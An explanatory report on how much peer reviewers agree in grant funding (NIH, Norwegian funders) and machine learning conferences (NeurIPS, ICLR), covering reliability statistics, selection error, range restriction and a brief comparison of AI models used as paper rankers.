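# Low reviewer agreement in grant and paper review, and what it means for funding AI safety research

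## How reviewer agreement is measured and how it affects selection

In peer review, experts judge research before someone funds or publishes it. Public funders, foundations, journals and academic conferences all use it. Usually a few reviewers score the same proposal or paper, and someone uses the scores to accept or reject it. Reviewers often disagree, and if they disagree enough, what gets funded or published depends partly on who did the reviewing. AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depends on grantmakers and machine learning conferences that also rely on a few expert judgements per decision.

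### How funders and conferences review

Much of the data on reviewer agreement comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the process. NIH sends each application to a review group and picks at least three members to write critiques, each of whom gives a preliminary overall score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The group normally meets to discuss the better-scoring half of its applications, and then every voting member, including those who wrote no critique, enters a final score. Members score in private, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID). NIH then averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.3 becomes 13. Because of a surge in applications, most groups currently discuss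 only 30–35% of those they receive, under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

Panel discussion changes relatively few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which it moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line, the cutoff score or rank for funding. The first few reviewers' scores therefore strongly affect which proposals are funded.

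Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, asks reviewers to give each paper an overall score from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) and to rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality separately. The area chair responsible for the paper writes a first summary of the reviews. The authors respond, the reviewers discuss the paper and can revise their scores, and the area chair recommends a decision. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across area chairs to keep standards consistent. No formula converts the scores into a decision, and NeurIPS tells area chairs to give more weight to the comments than to the scores. ICLR (2026), another leading machine learning conference, collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%.

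### Scores as quality plus error

The usual way to measure agreement starts from a very simple model:

score = proposal quality + error

"Quality" here means the average score a proposal would get from unlimited reviewers in the same pool. "Error" is whatever makes one reviewer's score differ from that average, including carelessness, a habit of scoring generously or harshly, and a different view of what makes a proposal good. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested some of these influences by showing reviewers mock comments on proposals and varying the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did, and a reviewer's general leniency also predicted scores.

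Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not from who scored them. For one reviewer's score, the single-reviewer reliability r is

r = quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Inter-rater reliability ranges from 0, where scores carry no information about which proposal the reviewer was reading, to 1, where every reviewer gives a proposal the same score. It is also the expected correlation between two independent reviewers' scores. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, put it at 0.34 for preliminary scores on NIH applications. Quality therefore accounts for 34% of the variance in scores and error for 66%, which makes a reviewer's typical error about 1.4 times as large as the typical difference in quality between a proposal and the average proposal.

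Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. With J reviewers the error variance in the average falls to one J-th of its original size, while the quality variance stays put. Substituting this into the definition of r gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

panel reliability = J·r / (1 + (J − 1)·r)

For r = 0.34 and three reviewers, panel reliability is 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. This is the expected correlation between the average scores of two independent panels of three reviewing the same applications. A conference can measure more directly how often decisions repeat by having two independent committees decide on the same papers, as NeurIPS has done.

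The formula assumes that reviewers score independently, which they no longer do after a meeting. Twenty members who have just listened to the same three colleagues may give nearly identical scores, but their agreement is weak evidence of what another group would have concluded. Reliability estimates therefore normally use scores from before the discussion.

### Why similar proposals lower the number

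Reliability is the ratio of quality variance to total variance, so it depends on the proposals as well as the reviewers. Suppose the quality variance of 0.34 and error variance of 0.66 above hold for a full pool of applications, and a researcher then studies only the strong ones. Because these are more alike, quality variance might fall to a quarter, or 0.085. Even if reviewers err exactly as much as before, single-reviewer reliability drops from 0.34 to 0.085 / 0.745, or 0.11, and the reliability of a three-reviewer panel drops from 0.61 to 0.28. If quality variance falls to a tenth, single-reviewer reliability is 0.05.

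This effect is called range restriction, and it affects any study that looks only at funded grants. A very low agreement figure from such a sample cannot show that review of the whole pool is arbitrary. It is still informative, because a funder that has already rejected the weak applications faces this same narrow range when it makes its hardest choices. Erosheva and colleagues caution that reviewers told to score against the full range of possible applications were not trying to separate the excellent from the very good, and might do better if asked.

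### Agreement and validity

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If they all scored proposals by the fame of the applicant's university, reliability would be close to 1, but the scores might have little to do with the science. The model can't be used to detect this, because a bias shared by the whole pool is counted in the quality term and raises measured reliability. This is a real risk at conferences. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment, which benefits mainstream approaches.

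Validity is how well scores track what the funder or conference wants to select. Measuring it would require an independent record of each proposal's worth, and Erosheva and colleagues note that no accepted standard of that kind exists. Some researchers have used publications and citations as a substitute, but others object that these counts miss novelty, rigour and potential. Unfunded proposals also usually leave no results to count. Studies of peer review often report reliability partly because they can measure it.

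Some disagreement is also useful. A statistician may spot a fatal flaw in a trial's design that a clinician misses, while the clinician sees that the treatment would never work in a real hospital. Their different scores lower reliability, but the funder learns more than it would from two statisticians. Reviewers who agree on the facts can also legitimately give different scores, because NIH gives them no formula for the overall score and tells them to weigh the criteria as appropriate for each application. A funder could raise reliability by recruiting reviewers with identical training, but it would probably make worse choices.

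That defence of disagreement is limited, because averaging the scores discards the reasons behind them. A fatal flaw that one reviewer found may become a middling score, and it is still a matter of luck for the applicant whether the statistician was on the panel. Low reliability therefore does not prove that reviewers are incompetent, but it means that different reviewers would often reach a different result, however good their reasons.

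### From reliability to wrong selections

A correlation of 0.61 counts as "good" agreement by a rule of thumb from psychological assessment. But funders need to know how many of the applications they pick are the wrong ones, which is hard to judge from the correlation alone.

*Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) gives a method for calculating selection error from panel reliability. The method assumes that quality and error are both normally distributed. The correlation between true quality and average score is then the square root of panel reliability. If a funder supports the top 18% of proposals by average score, the method calculates how much that group overlaps with the top 18% by true quality. The selection error is the share of selected proposals that are outside the true top 18%. Bartoš and Martinková call this the "false positive rate", but in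 most other settings that term means the share of undeserving candidates who are selected, which is a much smaller number.

For NIH, they used a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, an average of 2.79 reviewers per application and a success rate of 18%. Panel reliability is then 0.59, and the correlation between panel scores and true quality is 0.77. (The simplified cut-off formula in their paper omits the square root, but their result matches the calculation that includes it.) The selection error is 39.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38.0% to 41.6%. Out of 1,000 applications, NIH would fund 180. About 71 of those would fall outside the true top 180, displacing the same number of better applications.

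Choosing 180 applications at random would give a selection error of 82%, so review cuts the error by about half. More reviewers would cut it further, though slowly. The table applies the same model and parameters (r = 0.34, 18% selected) to panels of different sizes.

| Independent reviewers | Panel reliability | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 32% |
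| 10 | 0.84 | 24% |

Going from three reviewers to ten more than triples the work and still leaves about a quarter of the awards in the wrong hands.

The share of applications funded affects selection error at least as much as the reviewers do. Across the funders that Bartoš and Martinková compared, selection error ranged from 18% in a programme that supported about half its applicants to 75% in one that supported 5%, and most of the spread came from the success rates. DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous biomedical researcher, reports in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that NIH's overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in fiscal 2025, largely because NIH began paying for several years of a grant at once. At 13%, with reviewers no better or worse than before, the model gives a selection error of about 44%.

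These figures are a lower bound if the scores are not fully valid, because the calculation does not count the mistakes that occur when reviewers consistently reward the wrong thing. The bound is also approximate, since in Bartoš and Martinková's simulations the method was accurate when its assumptions held but noticeably less accurate when some reviewers scored more harshly than others. The 39.7% applies to a funder that funds strictly in order of preliminary scores, which NIH does not do.

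The count also gives every mistake equal weight, although most are small. Errors concentrate near the funding line, where a slight change in the average score can change the outcome. In the NIH example, nearly half of the wrongly funded applications truly rank between the top 18% and the top 30%, and only about one in seven comes from the bottom half of the pool. Whether a funder should worry about these near misses depends on how much better the best proposals are than the good ones, which reliability does not measure.

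The same calculation gives the chance that an application belongs in the true top 18%, based on where its average score ranks. The chance is about 91% at the first percentile, about 37% exactly at the 18% funding line, and about 27% at the 25th percentile, where applications get nothing. The difference between 37% and 27% is a weak basis for funding one application and rejecting another.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores, partly because of their "imperfect discriminative ability", and to report only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the second quarter or not discussed. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may still mark a real difference between the top and bottom of a group even if they fail to separate applications ranked close together. The numbers above support this objection, even within the top quarter. Applications at the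 first and 25th percentiles would carry the same label, although the former is more than three times as likely to be among the best 18%.

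## Repeated scoring of grant applications

The single-reviewer reliability of 0.34 comes from NIH records. The best-known experiment on NIH review produced an estimate of zero, and some writers have cited it as evidence that grant review is arbitrary.

### An experiment that found no agreement

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 researchers review 25 real cancer research applications for R01 grants, NIH's main award for a single research project. NIH had funded 16 of them on first submission and the other nine only after revision. For those nine, the reviewers read the original, rejected version. A retired NIH review officer recruited the reviewers from recent winners of National Cancer Institute grants and matched applications to their expertise.

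Erosheva and colleagues report that the analysis covered 83 ratings, about two per reviewer. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer was 0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. Even at 0.14, a panel of three reviewers would have a reliability of only 0.33.

Pier and colleagues also compared the strengths and weaknesses that each reviewer listed in their written critiques, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. Nor did reviewers agree on how a given number of strengths and weaknesses should translate into a score, although each reviewer was consistent, according to the UW–Madison news release *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. The researchers concluded that an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

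They also acknowledged that they could not say whether the finding would hold for a full pool of applications, because NIH eventually funded every project in the sample.

### What happened when the reviewers met

The reviewers also took part in mock panel meetings, which Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) analysed in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. The four panels, of 8 to 12 people each, followed NIH's procedure, with three reviewers assigned to each application. Of the reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 78% rated the meeting as very similar or identical to a real one.

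The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance. Alpha for individual scores was 0.08 before the meetings. After discussion, it averaged 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between the final scores of different panels.

One application, which the researchers call "Molloy", shows how this can happen. Its preliminary scores averaged exactly 3.0 in two of the panels, on a scale where lower is better. At the end of the discussion in one of them, the three assigned reviewers each announced a 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very favourable score. All three promptly changed to 5, and the application received a final score of 50. The other panel gave it 30. A third panel had scored it too poorly to discuss it.

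NIH's procedure also pushes the scores within a panel closer together. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and the other members are expected to score within that range or tell the panel if they don't. Alpha within panels was 0.55 for the assigned reviewers alone and 0.67 for all members.

Such agreement need not make the scores more accurate. Suppose each panel of three adopts the opinion of its most persuasive member, who is no better a judge than the others. The members then agree perfectly, but the panel's score contains one reviewer's full error instead of the average of three reviewers' errors. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, the expected correlation between two such panels falls from 0.61 to 0.34. Discussion can help when one member spots a real flaw that the others missed. If it mostly worked this way, separate panels should also move closer to each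 other, because every panel could find the same flaw.

Discussion did not bring the panels closer to agreement in this experiment. Pier and colleagues go further and argue that it drove them apart, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Alpha between panels fell from 0.23 for preliminary scores to −0.05 for final ones, but the 0.23 covers all the applications, while only the discussed ones have final scores. Among discussed applications, alpha between panels was already −0.01 before discussion. The average gap between the most and least favourable panel grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, but this comparison covers just 12 applications, and the published scores indicate that it leaves out any panel that did not discuss the application. The remaining panels had all liked the application beforehand, so their preliminary scores were bound to be close.

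The safer conclusion is that discussion did not increase agreement between the panels. The paper cites a supporting experiment at the Academy of Finland, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability.

### Does range restriction explain the zero?

Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to the 2018 result, which others had used to support the view that "there is complete arbitrariness in the peer review process". Their reliability estimate of 0.34 comes from a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications across the full range of quality, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.37. They found almost the same reliability, 0.37 for one reviewer and 0.64 for three, in 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs peer review for funders.

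They then ranked the NIH applications by average score and repeated the estimate using only the top of the list. The estimate dropped to exactly zero once they kept less than about the top 70% of applications. When they used only the bottom of the list instead, it didn't reach zero until they kept less than about 45%. This suggests that reviewers tell weak proposals apart better than strong ones.

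An estimate of exactly zero looks like a strong finding, but it partly reflects how the standard method works. With n reviewers per application, the method estimates the quality variance as

quality variance = (between-application mean square − within-application mean square) / n

The between-application mean square is n times the variance of the applications' average scores. The within-application mean square measures how much reviewers of the same application differ. Even if every application were equally good, the averages would still vary by luck, and subtracting the within-application mean square from the between-application one removes the variation expected from luck. If the averages vary less than that, the result is negative, which is impossible for a variance, so the method returns zero.

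A small study is quite likely to estimate reliability at zero when the true value is low but positive. With 25 applications and 83 independent ratings, the estimate would be exactly zero about one time in five if true reliability were 0.10, and about one time in three if it were 0.05. This would almost never happen if true reliability were 0.34. The zero in the 2018 experiment therefore means that reliability in that sample was low, but not necessarily zero.

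Range restriction explains some of the drop from 0.34, but probably not all. A weakness of the demonstration by Erosheva and colleagues is that they chose the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. Selecting on average scores reduces the variation between averages, including the part due to luck, but does not reduce the differences between reviewers. This pushes the estimate towards zero even when real differences in quality remain. Under the normal model from the previous section, keeping the top half by average score gives an estimate of zero, but if new reviewers scored that half, the reliability would be about 0.24.

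The 2018 experiment used new reviewers. If NIH had picked the top 18% by the average of three scores, many middling applications would have been funded by luck, and the funded group would keep about half of the original variance in quality. New reviewers should then show a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.21. If NIH had picked the true top 18%, the figure would be about 0.10. The upper end of the experiment's confidence interval is 0.14, and nine of its 25 applications were versions that NIH had turned down, which should have widened the range of quality. Range restriction can therefore fully account for the result only if NIH's original selection was much more accurate than the reliability of its scores implies. This calculation is rough, since real scores are not normally distributed and an interval from 25 applications is uncertain.

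Across a full pool of applications, NIH reviewers still agree far more than chance would produce, so their scores are not completely arbitrary. But much of that agreement is about which applications are weak, and funders usually have to choose among strong ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* puts the typical cutoff at NIH and other agencies between the top 10% and the top 20%. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to the scores of pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this difference arises because the fundable range was much narrower, so two reviewers' scores for a strong application could more easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Funders that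 use such a threshold face the same problem, though.

Erosheva and colleagues suggest distinguishing more finely among the top applications by bringing in new reviewers for the second stage or asking for direct comparisons instead of scores. NIH's existing second stage does not seem to provide these finer distinctions. Erosheva and colleagues cite evidence that assigned reviewers tend to keep their initial scores and that other panel members follow those scores closely.

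### A larger experiment with more rejected proposals

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used a sample that is harder to dismiss, made up of 48 R01 proposals from 12 areas of science. NIH had funded half of them at first submission, with an average score of 1.9. The other half were first versions that NIH had rejected, with an average score of 3.9 among those that received one. The researchers replaced the applicants' names and paid 412 scientists to review three proposals each. Every proposal got 21 to 30 reviews, compared with about three at NIH.

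Each proposal had many reviews and each reviewer scored several proposals, so the study could separate three sources of variation in the scores: differences between proposals, differences in how harshly reviewers scored, and everything else. The last was by far the largest. For the overall score, the study estimated a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and found that reaching 0.5 would take 12. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.08, less than a quarter of the figure from NIH's records.

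The sample still has some range restriction: it contains few really bad proposals, because NIH later funded revised versions of the rejected ones. But range restriction is a poor explanation for reliability this low. If the funded half came from the top 18% of applications and the rejected half from roughly the next 40%, the normal model would predict a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.26.

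The reviewers may have taken less care than they would at NIH, because they knew that the proposals were old and altered and that no funding depended on their scores. But 58% had served on a real NIH panel, and they expected to defend their reviews in a conference call (which never took place). The researchers also made every reviewer a primary reviewer, the role with the most responsibility, which they note may have made reliability look better than it is at NIH.

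Some of the agreement in NIH's records may also be agreement about the applicants. NIH's reviewers see real names, while both experiments replaced them. If reviewers share a view of who the leading scientists are, their scores will agree more, whether or not that view helps them judge the proposal. The criterion scores partly fit this explanation. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35 for three reviewers. They agreed much less about significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may judge investigators by counting past grants and publications, which would produce agreement without necessarily identifying the best science.

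None of these studies can show whether carelessness or reputation explains the gap. If the paid reviewers were careless, 0.34 is the better estimate of agreement in real NIH review, but if reputation explains the gap, 0.34 overstates how much reviewers agree about the research itself.

### Four Norwegian funders

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with mock review by using scores from real funding rounds and including unsuccessful applications. The researchers collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, covering 2013 to 2024, and analysed the 89,284 that met preset criteria. Scores ran from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

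| Funder | Average reviewers per application | Single-reviewer reliability | Panel reliability | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Norwegian Research Council | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

(The paper's text gives 15 for Foundation Dam, but its table and the Spearman–Brown formula both give 14.) The 0.75 threshold is a common convention for "good" reliability. None of the funders reaches it, and all have lower single-reviewer reliability than NIH. At an 18% success rate, panel reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 would give selection errors of about 45% to 37%.

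Small differences between reviewers' scores do not necessarily mean high reliability. Foundation Dam's reviewers differed the least in absolute terms, deviating from an application's average score by 0.54 points, yet it has the lowest single-reviewer reliability. This is another case of range restriction, because its scores were also the most bunched together. To the extent that its applicants really are similar in quality, better reviewers would not help much.

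The study mainly aimed to find out what predicts disagreement, and the data supported only four of the researchers' 15 predictions. Reviews by specialists, whom funders pick for their knowledge of a topic, showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews, after adjusting for how in-depth the review was. The researchers had expected specialists to agree more. The study also classed specialist reviews as in-depth, and in-depth reviews showed about 6% less disagreement, so the net difference between a specialist and an ordinary panel member is closer to 10%. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people reasonably disagree, or they may receive the most complicated applications. The study of reviewer pairs described above also found slightly larger score differences between more expert reviewers. A funder that recruits specialists may well get better advice, but it should not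 expect more consistent scores.

Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement. Differences between applications explained 24.1%, and 55.2% was unexplained, which includes things like one reviewer's reaction to one proposal. These percentages are shares of the variation in how much reviewers disagreed, not in the scores themselves. Hesselberg and colleagues tested the effect of harshness more directly by adjusting every reviewer's scores to remove general harshness or leniency, and average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

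The most obvious kinds of reviewer training, such as calibration exercises that teach harsh and lenient reviewers to use the scale in the same way, address a problem that causes very little of the disagreement at these funders. The 2018 experiment found that reviewers convert weaknesses into scores differently. But if each reviewer had a fixed personal conversion rate, adjusting for harshness should have removed much more of the disagreement at these funders. The 2018 experiment had only two ratings per reviewer, too few to show whether the differences were lasting habits or reactions to particular applications.

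Calibration might still help with differences between panels, which are hard to measure with the Norwegian data. Pier and colleagues suggest giving every panel in a field the same benchmark applications to score, and Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, propose training chairs to notice when a panel is inventing its own standards. Neither idea has much evidence yet. A recent Cochrane review, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers and no clear evidence that any method works.

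Hesselberg and colleagues expect somewhat more from clearer criteria and structured review forms, though they think the gains would be incremental. Averaging over more reviewers has a more predictable benefit, which a funder can calculate in advance, but it requires much more reviewing. Foundation Dam would have to triple its reviewing to reach 0.75, and even then, at an 18% success rate, about 30% of its awards would go to applications outside the true top group.

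## Conference papers judged by two committees

The grant studies compare scores, so estimating how many funding decisions would change with different reviewers requires a model. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured differences in acceptance decisions directly by having two independent committees each decide on the same randomly chosen papers.

### The 2014 and 2021 experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers into two groups at random, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the same fields. Both committees finished reviewing 166 of the papers and disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. The result surprised many researchers, although Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%.

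Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions. They duplicated 10% of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, who weren't told about the experiment. The submitting authors knew about it and answered both sets of reviews. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, one committee recommended accepting 206 and the other 195.

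| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The next-to-last row shows the turnover of the accepted list, which is the share of accepted papers that would be replaced if the conference reran its review. Turnover is much higher than the disagreement rate because both committees reject most papers, and every shared rejection counts as agreement.

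If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and 77.3% of the accepted list would change from one committee to the other. In the 2021 experiment, both figures were about a third lower than this. The 2014 estimate of how much of the accepted list would change is very uncertain because each committee accepted only about 40 papers, but the larger 2021 experiment produced almost the same figure. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions noisier.

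They also note that some authors put more effort into defending the copy with better reviews, which could make the two committees disagree more often. In 50 cases the authors responded only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy. NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so these cases explain very few of the 203 disagreements. Smaller differences in effort may have mattered more, because the committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

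Withdrawals, by contrast, lower the measured disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing the reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Excluding them raises disagreement to 26.6% (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*). Both committees would probably have rejected most of them, so neither figure is clearly better.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 papers compete for 227 places. Two committees score every paper, their average scores correlate at 0.586, as the final scores did in 2021, and each committee accepts its top 227. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected result is:

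- Both committees accept 116 papers.
- Each committee accepts another 111 that the other rejects.
- Both committees reject 662 papers.

The two committees would disagree on 222 papers (22%), and a rerun would change 111 of the 227 acceptances (49%). The rates observed at NeurIPS were 23% and 51%. The modest correlation between scores is therefore enough to explain the turnover, even though area chairs do not decide by score alone.

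When two committees disagree about a paper, either may have erred, so a turnover of 49% does not mean that 49% of accepted papers are mistakes. The same model gives a selection error of about 37%.

The correlation of 0.586 is close to the 0.61 for panels of three NIH reviewers. With the NIH figure and the same acceptance rate, turnover would be 47%. By this standard, machine learning conferences are not unusually arbitrary, but they may use more reviewers to reach similar agreement. Huang infers from public records that NeurIPS papers in 2021 usually had four reviewers, which would put single-reviewer reliability at 0.26, compared with 0.34 at NIH. If papers had three reviewers, single-reviewer reliability would be 0.32.

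Discussion and author responses again did little to increase agreement between the committees. The correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final scores.

### How much is one reviewer's opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence tried to find out where the inconsistency came from by splitting each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = quality shared by all reviewers + reviewer's harshness or leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

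The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Harshness again accounted for little of the total, under 9%. About half of the remaining variation was "subjective", meaning that other reviewers did not share it.

That estimate is probably too low. Cortes and Lawrence note that it implies a correlation of 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed between committees. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of three reviewers should then correlate at 0.75, well above 0.55 even allowing for sampling error. Their simulation of the conference also predicts too much agreement, with about 63% of accepted papers being accepted again in a rerun, when only about half were.

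One likely explanation is that reviewers of the same paper influenced each other, as reviewers did on the mock NIH panels. With three reviewers, 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, so the subjective share may be closer to 70%.

Committees can reach different "subjective" judgments even when they review carefully. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and got responses on 99. In 48% of responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair agreed with their own committee, and in 7%, with the other committee. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had recommended accepting, including one as a spotlight, because the other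 committee had found a fatal flaw.

### Being more selective

NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights, and the rest appear as posters. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks, with only three in common. Between them they named 48 spotlights, and the other committee rejected 26 of these (54%), compared with 51% of posters. In this small sample, the other committee was no more likely to accept a spotlight than a poster.

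Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if NeurIPS raised or lowered its acceptance threshold, using area chairs' notes on which decisions could move up or down. The table compares their results with the normal model from the worked example.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Observed turnover | Turnover in the normal model | Turnover at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 74% | 97% |
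| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63% | 55% | 84% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 51% | 49% | 77% |
| Also rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 43% | 40% | 66% |

They conclude that a much more selective conference would be more arbitrary, while a less selective one might not be appreciably less so. Any noisy ranking would become more arbitrary if it were much more selective, as it was for grant funders with low success rates. The committees agreed somewhat less about the top papers than the model predicts, but that gap is based on very few papers. The model predicts that both committees would choose about seven of the same papers for talks, and they chose three. Choosing talks may also be more subjective, since it involves guessing what will interest a broad audience. The middle rows also contain some error, because area chairs did not always update their notes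 when a decision changed.

### Newer evidence from ICLR

Huang describes the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of this kind, and tries to estimate the same quantity from public ICLR data on 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. Huang fits a model of paper quality and reviewer noise to each year's scores, then simulates two committees reviewing every paper, which gives an estimated disagreement of 20–25%.

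This figure is probably too low. When Huang applied the method to the conditions of NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual rate was 26.6% among papers not withdrawn. ICLR's public scores date from after discussion, which inflates apparent agreement about quality. Unpredictable decisions by area chairs could also explain the gap. The work is exploratory, and Huang chose several parts of the analysis after seeing results.

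ICLR submissions grew about 24-fold over the period, but Huang found no robust trend in disagreement. For a fixed number of reviewers, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year. With two reviewers, about two-thirds of that rise disappeared when the analysis included withdrawn papers. ICLR's move from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021 also offset some of the increase.

Scores may also mean different things in different fields. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers scoring about 5 out of 10, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 53% and the five with the lowest averaged 7%. This comparison uses only the extremes and combines years with different acceptance thresholds. In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rates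 between two topics at that score was 6 percentage points.

Chance could explain much of even that gap. If each topic had 75 papers at that score and a true acceptance rate of 30%, chance would produce a typical gap of about 5 percentage points. A joint test across 146 topics is better evidence. It found that topic helps predict acceptance after accounting for score and year (p = 0.028). The effect seems real but modest, and Xu and colleagues stress that it does not show bias. Area chairs may be correcting for harsh scoring in some fields, or using information that the scores leave out.

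Conferences have begun changing how they handle scores and submissions. Xu and colleagues report that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, adopted a policy for 2026 in which authors with several submissions rank their own papers and the conference adjusts the scores to fit that order. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites evidence from ICML 2023 that this gives a better estimate of a paper's expected review score. The policy could therefore reduce noise, but co-authors in a 2021 NeurIPS survey disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time, so authors' rankings are imperfect too. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing in natural language processing, capped authors at 20 submissions from October 2026. That may leave more reviewing time per paper but does not directly address disagreement.

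### Do the scores predict influence?

Agreement between committees doesn't show whether their judgments are valid, so Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among the 414 papers presented at the conference, average review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

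Part of the difference arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is still lower, but only by about two standard errors. The correlation among rejected papers may also be partly due to better-scored papers finding more prominent outlets and gaining citations from the exposure.

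Citations are a poor measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations miss a paper's use in industry or public policy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, add that they depend on how many people work on a topic, when a paper comes out and how heavily its authors promote it. NeurIPS also did not ask reviewers to predict citations with their main score, and asked about potential impact in a separate yes-or-no question. Among accepted papers, answers to that question correlated with citations somewhat better than the main score did, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to review and to build on.

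The citation data therefore give no strong reason to trust fine distinctions among accepted papers, but they do not show that the reviewers misjudged quality.

### AI reviewers can be consistent without being right

AI reviewers might be an easy way to reduce disagreement, if that were the only aim. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four models, all since superseded: OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each model ranked papers by comparing them two at a time, and the researchers counted the top 25% as accepted. They then compared the accepted lists from different models and from two runs of the same model. Many pairs of lists disagreed less than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when both lists came from the same company's models. But some pairs from different companies' models disagreed more than random selections would.

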